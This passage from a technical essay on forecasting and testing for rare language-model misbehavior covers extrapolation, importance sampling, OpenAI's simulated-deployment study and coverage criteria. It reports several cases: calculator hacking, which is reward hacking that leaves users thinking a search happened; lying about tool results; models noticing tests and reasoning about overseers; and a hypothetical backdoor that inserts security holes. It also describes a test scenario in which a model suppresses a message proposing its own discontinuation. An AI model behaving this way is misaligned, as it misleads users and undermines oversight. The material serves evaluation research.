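Ten points are few to base a forecast on. In the invented example, if the riskiest prompt had come out at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, a line through the two end points would give a forecast of 2 percent instead of 32 percent for the worst of 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and give no margin of error for their forecasts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the most thorough examination of the method so far, shows that some error remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten points, that error leans toward forecasts that are too high, which probably helps explain why only 34 percent of the original forecasts were too low. A tail that bends adds further error. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family in the limit, but its tail curves downward at any practical sample size,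 so a straight line gives forecasts that are too high. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecasts are too low, which is the more dangerous error.

The worst errors come from a kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusual type that the model handles badly. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 prompts in use will contain about ten. The line then describes the ordinary prompts very well but is useless for those ten. Anthropic's summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and estimating the temperature further down. That estimate would be wrong if there were a hot spring at the bottom.

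This kind of underestimate seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a crude measure of misbehavior, but the result means a developer can't treat the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

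Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They fine-tuned models so that the extrapolated line predicts the models' worst scores accurately, much as software engineers design programs to be easy to test. In a game in which a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far rarer. But in a version without the safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability on new prompts rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

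### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation. It changes the sampling to make the failure common, then corrects for the change. If a particular bad output becomes 1,000 times as likely, each time it appears counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied it to language models before Jones and colleagues' work. They estimated how often random strings of tokens would make a given token the model's top choice, and picked tokens for which the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They knew the true probabilities because their models had only one to four layers, small enough to run over 4 billion times. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolates from the model's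 internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in using the activations, because importance sampling must find some failures to weigh, and a search may find none. The $3/n$ bound and the ten-point line don't require finding any failures.

Later work has extended the idea to larger models and more realistic behavior. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a copy of the model altered to refuse less, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. This would let a forecaster use the probability of any harmful answer, not only of one fixed sentence. They also found that rewording a request can change this probability sharply. The most harmful of 25 innocuous rewordings of one request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. They report accurate predictions of the worst case on unseen requests, but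 the test was easy. They split the rewordings into two sets at random, so most requests had versions in both, and the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviors without access to a model's internals. They raise a threshold in stages, estimate what share of the prompts that passed the previous threshold also pass the next, and multiply the shares. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The estimates changed considerably depending on how they generated the prompts, and they insist that such a probability describes a model together with a distribution of prompts rather than the model alone.

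Agents are the next case to consider, since an agent that works for hours has many more chances to do something irreversible. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, start from the example of an agent that deletes a production database, and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their experiments measure events such as whether certain tokens appear in the output of GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast an agent's worst results, but their agent was a small neural network that steers around traps on a grid. Both ways of measuring elicitation probability are awkward to apply to a language-model agent. Countless sequences of actions can delete a database, so no single text can represent them, and each sample is a complete run of the task. Testing a thousand situations 100 times each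 would take 100,000 runs, each of which might last hours.

### Triggers outside the sampled prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, but concede that attackers adapt and that users find new applications. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even distributions that are arbitrarily similar by two standard measures can differ by any amount in the tail, once the number of prompts is large enough. Jones and colleagues say the deployments they tested were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody can check that forecast before release.

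The method cannot forecast behavior that depends on a specific trigger if the trigger is missing from the evaluation prompts. Suppose a model writes sound code unless the context names a certain company, in which case it inserts a security hole. If no evaluation prompt names the company, the elicitation probabilities may be tiny and lie exactly on a line, and the forecast will be reassuring at any scale. Similarly, testing the online shop at 99.99 euros does not show whether its prices are correct at 100. Near misses help only when the sampled prompts contain, to some degree, the conditions that cause the failure.

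Wu and Hilton propose a way around this for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being tested. The tester would construct a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident. A specific trigger would have a tiny probability under such a distribution, perhaps far below the one in a billion that researchers have so far been able to estimate in small models.

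## Testing under realistic use: OpenAI's simulated deployments

Both the $3/n$ bound and the ten-point line apply only to the mixture of prompts that the tester sampled. A developer who wants to know how often users will meet a misbehavior therefore needs prompts in the proportions of real use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives software engineers a systematic way to work out those proportions as an operational profile, which lists every operation a system performs and its probability. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile of a call-forwarding service, in which answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 18 percent of operations, unanswered ones 17 percent and fax calls 15 percent. If testers draw test cases in these proportions, the share of tests that fail estimates how often the system will fail in use. A profile takes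 work to obtain, but *More reliable software faster and cheaper*, a StickyMinds article on Musa's method, argues that an imperfect one is better than none.

### Finding faults or estimating reliability

Operational testing draws inputs from the operational profile and waits for failures to turn up. Only a small minority of companies tested software this way, according to *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). Most did debug testing, which means choosing inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as extreme values or heavy loads, so that programmers can repair whatever breaks. Engineers disagreed sharply about which was better. Teams that used a development method called Cleanroom generally dropped debug testing. One critic, Beizer, attacked Cleanroom for creating false confidence, and the idea of dropping debug testing also disturbed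 experienced developers of flight-control software.

The argument for operational testing is that some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

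Frankl and colleagues therefore compared testing methods by delivered reliability, the chance that a program works in operation after programmers have repaired everything the tests revealed. Earlier studies had mostly asked how likely a method was to find at least one failure, so a method scored just as well for finding a trivial one. In their mathematical models, each kind of testing did better in some cases. Debug testing does well if the tester guesses correctly where the faults are, and operational testing does well if the profile is accurate. However, the models weight a fault only by how often it causes failures, not by how bad those failures are.

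Most propensity evaluations are debug testing in this sense, so they can find misbehavior but say little about its rate in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a good approximation to an operational profile in its logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to use those logs. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

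An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The researchers add anything important to their list of categories and finalize the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates. If the instructions had changed, a difference in the rates could come from the judge rather than the model.

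Let $D_Y$ be the mixture of conversation openings that model $Y$ met in use, and let $p_X(h)$ be the elicitation probability of opening $h$ for the new model $X$. The forecast estimates

$$r(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\left[\,p_X(h)\,\right]$$

which is the average elicitation probability over the old model's operational profile. One run per opening is enough for an unbiased estimate, because the average covers the randomness of the replies as well as the variety of the openings. Jones and colleagues had to measure each prompt's probability separately because they were forecasting the worst prompt rather than the average.

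Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 categories of content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's emotional dependence, and nine of misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5, acting as the judge, labeled only the last reply in each conversation. The sample excluded business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The main results therefore apply to ordinary consumer chat.

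### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used it in launch decisions, and it covers nine of the content categories. The second was to assume that a new model misbehaves as often as the previous one.

Across three releases, 13 of the rates that Challenging Prompts covers changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where it drew no bad answers from any model and so could not show a change. Without that category, the simulation predicted 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Including small changes, the simulation predicted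 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts predicted 16.

Developers don't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful for them to know how reliable the simulation is when it predicts a large change. In the published figures for these nine categories, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them.

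OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5×. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of the behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that gets the order of magnitude right will produce a high correlation.

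These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

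The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. For each category, the researchers scored a forecast rate $p$ by how surprising it made the later count of $K$ flagged replies out of $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

The simulation scored better (lower) in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three. The score gives most weight to common behaviors and large errors. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its failure with fabricated facts almost exactly offset that success. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

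Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer to the truth than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The simulation was closer in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less.

OpenAI's account of the study's history is a good argument for registering forecasts. The team registered its first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but made after the release. The team later found two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. One was a typing mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts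 at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. The p-value against the assumption of no change was 0.64 for the March forecasts and 0.20 for the April ones, then rose to 0.66 after the corrections. The final p-value against Challenging Prompts was 0.047, but the team declines to call that confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

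Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search, so a user may believe that it looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, earning a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the company found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. When the researchers later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the behavior, so the method would have caught it before release.

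This is a single success with a fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, and the researchers calculated how rare a new misbehavior would have to be for the audit to miss it. They assumed that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior. Under those assumptions, the audit would very probably have caught anything more common than about 1 in 35,000. That is nearly seven times the rate that the $3/n$ bound would give for a clean run of the same size, largely because the audit needs ten examples rather than one. Apart from calculator hacking, the assumption that the audit always detects a behavior that occurs ten times is untested.

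The same behavior produced the worst forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have concluded that the problem had nearly gone away, when it had tripled.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different prompts. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

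$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

where $r(5.4)$ is the rate in real use. The first ratio on the right compares old openings with new ones in the same simulation, so it isolates the change in prompts. The other compares simulation with reality on the same model's traffic, so it isolates the environment. One can be above 1 and the other below, in which case they partly cancel.

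The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will type. However, nobody has yet shown how well the repaired method forecasts a new release.

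### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, so the model is less likely to change its behavior. The researchers showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent for six groups of traditional tests. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make the traditional tests recognizable. The real conversations it mislabeled were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

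GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar gap. In 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of simulated ones, the model reasoned about how its overseers would judge it. It did so in 62 percent of runs on tests for scheming and 76 percent of runs on tests for reward hacking.

In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the results do not cover a model continuing another model's conversations. A new model does that in a real forecast, and it might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

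### Agents and outside auditors

Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

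OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4. A judge model was given a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulation had all of it. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real use.

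However, the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The tasks came from employee traffic for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, which makes them easier to reconstruct than most. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study does not report whether it was.

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so the researchers tested how well auditors could forecast misbehavior from public data. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used, which people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64 percent of comparisons,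 slightly better than chance.

Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, though that difference could be due to chance. A larger obstacle is that only the company can measure the real rate, so an auditor needs its help to check a forecast after release.

### What past traffic leaves out

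OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If people send a model a billion messages a day, a misbehavior at that rate happens 5,000 times a day. Missing harassment or flattery at that rate may be acceptable, but missing help with making a weapon is not. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favors the conversations most likely to go wrong. This reduces the sampling needed to find rare failures, provided the logs contain the situations that lead to them.

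Past conversations will not always resemble the way people use a new model. Suppose a new model is the first that can reliably run a small company's accounts overnight. Its users will give it bank passwords and leave it alone for hours, and no earlier conversation shows how it behaves in that situation. Software engineers had a milder form of this problem. Wohlin noted that a program's usage changes when it gains new services or its users change their habits, and proposed a way to recertify reliability without repeating all the tests. With language models, the improvement that makes a new release worth testing may also change how people use it.

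It is unclear from the GPT-5 releases how serious this is, because each was a modest step from the last. Even so, usage was not stable. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during a single model's lifetime than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the standing instructions during that time. The researchers think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

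Frankl and colleagues ignore the severity of failures, which matters here. They note that their analysis could be applied separately to each level of severity, but a random sample of past conversations will usually contain no failures at the most severe level. Testers still have to deliberately construct situations that might cause these failures, and OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing. Simulation is much better suited to common misbehavior, because the older tests give a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

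### Reliable for whom

A forecast for all of ChatGPT is an average over very different users. Suppose a model flatters its user in 5 percent of conversations in which someone asks for feedback on their own work, and in 0.1 percent of all others. If 2 percent of conversations are requests for feedback, the overall rate is about 0.2 percent. A novelist who asks for feedback in half of their conversations would be flattered in about 2.6 percent of all their conversations, which is about 13 times the average.

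HIP-LLM, the reliability model that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed, builds this dependence on the user into its calculation. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the chance of success in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, the overall chance of success is

$$p_L = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}$$

where the weights $W_i$ and $\Omega_{ij}$ are the operational profile, meaning how often a user's tasks fall into each domain and subdomain. Results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps where there are few tests. The assessor can state prior beliefs as ranges, and the model then returns a range of answers.

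In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 91 percent of questions correctly on one reading test and 55 percent on another. For a user whose questions are nine-tenths of the easier kind, these scores imply 87 percent correct answers and a 26 percent chance of ten correct answers in a row. With the proportions reversed, the figures are 59 percent and 0.5 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 and 84 percent, the choice of profile made little difference. (GPT-4o's low score is odd, since the smaller GPT-4o mini got 82 percent on the same test, so it may partly reflect how the experiment scored the answers.)

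These tests measure capability rather than disposition, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues invented the profiles to illustrate the method. They also assume that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes long conversations, chatbots with memory, and agents. OpenAI could use its logs to measure real profiles for the same calculation. For example, it could separately report how often a model encourages emotional dependence when the user seems distressed, since an average over all conversations can hide a high rate among the people most at risk.

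Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues that any claim about a model's reliability should name the users, the conditions of use, and the exact version of the service. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a company is testing a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. The company accepts the model only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure in a conversation with one of its own customers is below 2.5 percent. Serious failures include disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved. If the tests give an estimate of 1.8 percent with an upper bound of 2.9 percent, the company should not accept the model, even though the estimate is below the limit.

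Researchers have not yet tested Zhao's full procedure on a real service. Zhao expects that the unit of assessment for agents may have to be a whole task, because an agent can do damage along the way and still deliver a correct result. Zhao also warns that a low average failure rate does not show that a system is safe or secure. Attackers adapt their prompts to a model's defenses, so the operational profile of ordinary users does not predict how often attacks will succeed.

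## When to stop testing: code coverage, neuron coverage and coverage of behaviors

Sampling past conversations shows how often common misbehavior occurs, but testers have to construct rare and severe situations themselves. They then need an adequacy criterion, in practice usually a checklist, to decide when they have constructed enough. Pezzè and Young (2007) describe a criterion as a set of obligations, which a test set satisfies if every test passes and each obligation is met by at least one test. For statement coverage, each obligation is to run one executable statement in the program.

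### What the theory promised

Dijkstra's principle has a theoretical exception. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that tests can show that a program has no errors if they are chosen by a criterion that is both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail, and valid if, for every error in the program, at least one of those test sets can reveal it. If one such test set passes, reliability means that all the others would pass too, and validity means that any error would have made at least one of them fail. The program therefore has no errors.

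Such a criterion is hard to find. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, recounts that researchers soon recognized that no computable criterion has both properties, and turned to practical approximations. Today's coverage measures are such approximations, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. With a language model, reliability fails immediately, because the same test set can pass one day and fail the next.

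Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, proposed axioms that any sensible criterion for adequate testing should satisfy. One is that every program must have some adequate test set. Statement coverage violates this, because a program may contain a line that no input can reach. Another is that adequate tests of a program's parts may not adequately test the whole, which is equally true of a model and its tools. Only two of the five criteria Weyuker examined satisfied all the axioms.

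### Every line run and the fault still missed

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty program that a language model might write. The version below has the same fault in slightly different code. It should average the whole numbers from `n` to `m`, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if `n` is greater than `m`.

```
def rounded_avg(n, m):
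    total = sum(range(n, m + 1))
    count = m - n + 1
    average = round(total / count)
    return bin(average)
```

A test with 1 and 5 runs every line and correctly returns 3 in binary. A test with 7 and 13 also runs every line and gives the right answer, 10. Statement coverage is 100 percent, but the program never checks whether `n` is greater than `m`. Given 7 and 5, it returns zero in binary instead of −1, and given 7 and 6, it crashes because it divides by zero. A tester guided by coverage has no reason to try either input, since neither would run a new line.

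Test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults, but this may only be because they contain more tests, which run more lines and have more chances to hit a fault. To separate the effects of size and coverage, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test sets for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each one caught. Among test sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault-finding was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as making every decision in the code go both ways, did not predict fault-finding any better.

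### Counting neurons

Code coverage says almost nothing about a neural network, because practically every input runs the same few lines of arithmetic. What the network has learned is in its weights. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, therefore counted neurons, the network's individual computing units. A neuron is covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold $t$:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,i : \max_{x \in T} a_i(x) > t\,\}\right|}{N}$$

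where $T$ is the test set, $a_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $N$ is the number of neurons.

Researchers proposed many refinements to neuron coverage, but evidence against the basic idea soon appeared. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified existing attack methods to generate tests with higher neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased toward particular predictions.

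Most of that work concerned networks that process images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven neuron coverage criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They asked whether coverage responds to errors, the variety of inputs and the balance of input categories, and whether it can guide a search for new errors.

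To answer the question about errors, they started with 5,000 texts that a model had handled correctly and added slightly altered versions. Some alterations were harmless, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow", while others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the model give a wrong answer. On average, the versions that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones did, so coverage responded to new text but hardly at all to whether the model got it wrong.

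At the lowest threshold, the original 5,000 texts activated practically every neuron in BERT, a small model from 2018, and BERT had classified all of them correctly. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have reported no failures, yet Ren and colleagues produced thousands by making small changes to those same texts.

Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. On classification tasks, it put test sets in the expected order of diversity in 26 of 33 cases and of category balance in 30 of 33. It also helped a little to find errors. Of 10,000 texts produced by random alterations, 15.89 percent caused an error. The error rate was 16.04 percent when the search kept building on alterations that raised DeepXplore's original measure, and 20.45 percent when it combined three criteria.

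### Counting directions related to harm

Most neurons have little to do with any particular disposition, which may be why counting all of them works so badly. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count only what they call safety concepts. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and record the activity in its middle layers. They then reduce this activity to 64 directions with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The prompts that score highest on one direction are about making weapons, and those that score highest on another are about self-harm. The simplest of their six criteria is the share of directions that at least one test activates strongly. Another is the number of pairs of directions that some test activates together.

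They compared these criteria with five neuron criteria on three 7-billion-parameter models. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised neuron coverage by an average of 22 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on another, compared with 1 and 3 percent for RACC. They also mixed useful tests with an equal number of harmless or repetitive ones, then used coverage to select half the pool. On the first benchmark, between 66 and 75 percent of the tests selected by RACC were useful, compared with 25 percent for neuron coverage, which is about half what random selection would have achieved.

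RACC is therefore a reasonable way to sort tests, but that doesn't make it a good stopping rule. Wei and colleagues used prompts whose outcomes they already knew, so they did not test whether high coverage means that few failures remain to be found. One of their results suggests that it doesn't. For the Qwen model on the second benchmark, the starting test set already activated practically all the directions and pairs of directions, and the researchers still had successful attacks to add to it. Pairs are also easy to cover. For the Vicuna model, the prompt that added the most was a fairly innocent question about protecting user data from hackers, which activated 24 directions at once and so covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs.

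The criterion is also limited by the 100 prompts used to calibrate it. Tests from categories of harm missing from those prompts scored 25 percent lower than tests from matching categories. Wei and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts, but it also means that a tester trying to raise the score would be led away from any kind of harm that nobody had thought to include. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have, and it has so far been applied only to harmful requests. A version for another behavior, such as flattery, would need its own calibration prompts.

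### Counting requirements

Tambon and colleagues count the requirements in the written request for a program, rather than lines or neurons. The request for `rounded_avg` has three: take the average; round it and convert it to binary; and return −1 when `n` is greater than `m`. Only a test where `n` is greater than `m`, such as `rounded_avg(7, 5)`, covers the last requirement, so a test set without one has an obvious gap.

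One method for finding gaps in test coverage automatically is to ask a language model whether a test follows from the request and measure its confidence. The method then artificially increases the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If this clearly raises the model's confidence that the test follows from the request, that requirement counts as covered.

They compared this with statement coverage on 156 faulty programs whose faults an initial set of tests had missed. GPT-4.1-nano wrote additional tests, with either the unexecuted lines or the uncovered requirements marked. The tests guided by requirements caught 82 of the faults, and those guided by lines caught 32. In a version of the check that Inozemtseva and Holmes had applied to code coverage, higher prompt coverage still went with a better chance of catching a fault when the size of the test set was held fixed. This advantage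 shrank as the number of tests grew.

This is good evidence that a coverage criterion can lead testers to undiscovered failures, but the failures were in programs written by a language model, not in the model's own dispositions. A tester could apply the same idea to dispositions by marking each statement in OpenAI's Model Spec that has at least one test. This would be useful, but Zhang and colleagues found that careful judges read some of those statements differently, and a statement would count as covered even if only one reading had been tested. A requirement that the Spec's writers forgot would also go untested, as the missing check in `rounded_avg` did.

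### Behaviors crossed with situations

Evaluators of dispositions mostly use a simpler criterion. They list the behaviors that worry them, cross the list with a set of situations, and try to test every combination. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this grid, crossing 14 categories of unsafe content with eight languages to give 112 cells. It counts a cell as covered only if an automated attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. The score depends on both the attacker and the model, so a low score can mean either a safe model or a weak attacker. A cell with 900 successful attacks also counts the same as a cell with none. Counting every cell the testers have tried, whatever the result, would better measure how thorough the testing was.

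That still leaves open how many tests a cell needs. One clean run in each cell would fill the grid, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound after a single clean run is a failure rate of 95 percent. Excluding a rate of 1 percent in one cell takes 299 clean, independent tests. If all 112 cells in fact failed 1 percent of the time, though, five or six of them would still pass by luck. To be 95 percent confident about all the cells at once, the tester has to divide the permitted 5 percent error among them:

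$$(1 - 0.01)^n \le \frac{0.05}{112} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 768$$

This comes to 86,016 varied tests for the whole grid.

Besides language, situations vary in the role the model plays, the tools it can use, how long the conversation has lasted and how upset the user is. Eight such aspects with four possible values each produce $4^8$, or 65,536, situations. With 20 behaviors, the grid has about 1.3 million cells, and each further aspect quadruples that number.

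Software testers faced the same explosion in combinations with programs that have many settings, and one of their responses was pairwise testing. The tests only have to include every combination of values for each pair of settings, rather than for all the settings together. With eight aspects of four values each, there are 28 pairs of aspects and 16 combinations for each pair, or 448 in total. Every test covers 28 of these, so about 30 well-chosen tests are enough, or about 600 scenarios for 20 behaviors.

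A small example shows both the saving and the cost. Consider the scenario in which a model selects workplace messages for a chief executive, and suppose that three conditions can each be present or absent:

| Test | A message proposes discontinuing the AI | The instructions stress a long-term goal | Nobody else will see the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
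| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so these four tests cover every pair that all eight possible tests would cover. But no test has all three conditions present. If the model suppresses the message only in that case, all four tests will pass, however often the tester repeats them. The larger example has 3,584 combinations of three values, and 30 tests can cover at most 1,680 of them.

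Pairwise testing is popular because many software faults depend on only one or two settings. It's unclear whether the same is true of misbehavior in language models. The innocuous rewording that Angell and colleagues found made a harmful answer far more likely, but most grids would put it in the same cell as the original request.

### Behaviors that nobody has named

Adding tests to a grid of listed behaviors does not reveal a behavior that is missing from the list. Before GPT-5.1, no reasonable evaluator would have listed calculator hacking, so a tester could have filled every cell of a large grid and reported complete coverage without testing for it. A test might have triggered the behavior by accident, but a judge told to look for something else would probably have missed it. OpenAI's audit could find it because the search was not limited to a list.

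A fixed list also becomes less useful over time. Hu and colleagues point out that if developers train a model against the listed examples, a higher refusal rate may only mean that the model has memorized them. Coverage of the list would still be 100 percent. They propose defining categories of harm instead of individual examples, so that the attacker can look for new cases within a category. This helps with unforeseen examples, but someone still has to write the categories.

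### Finding gaps and deciding to stop

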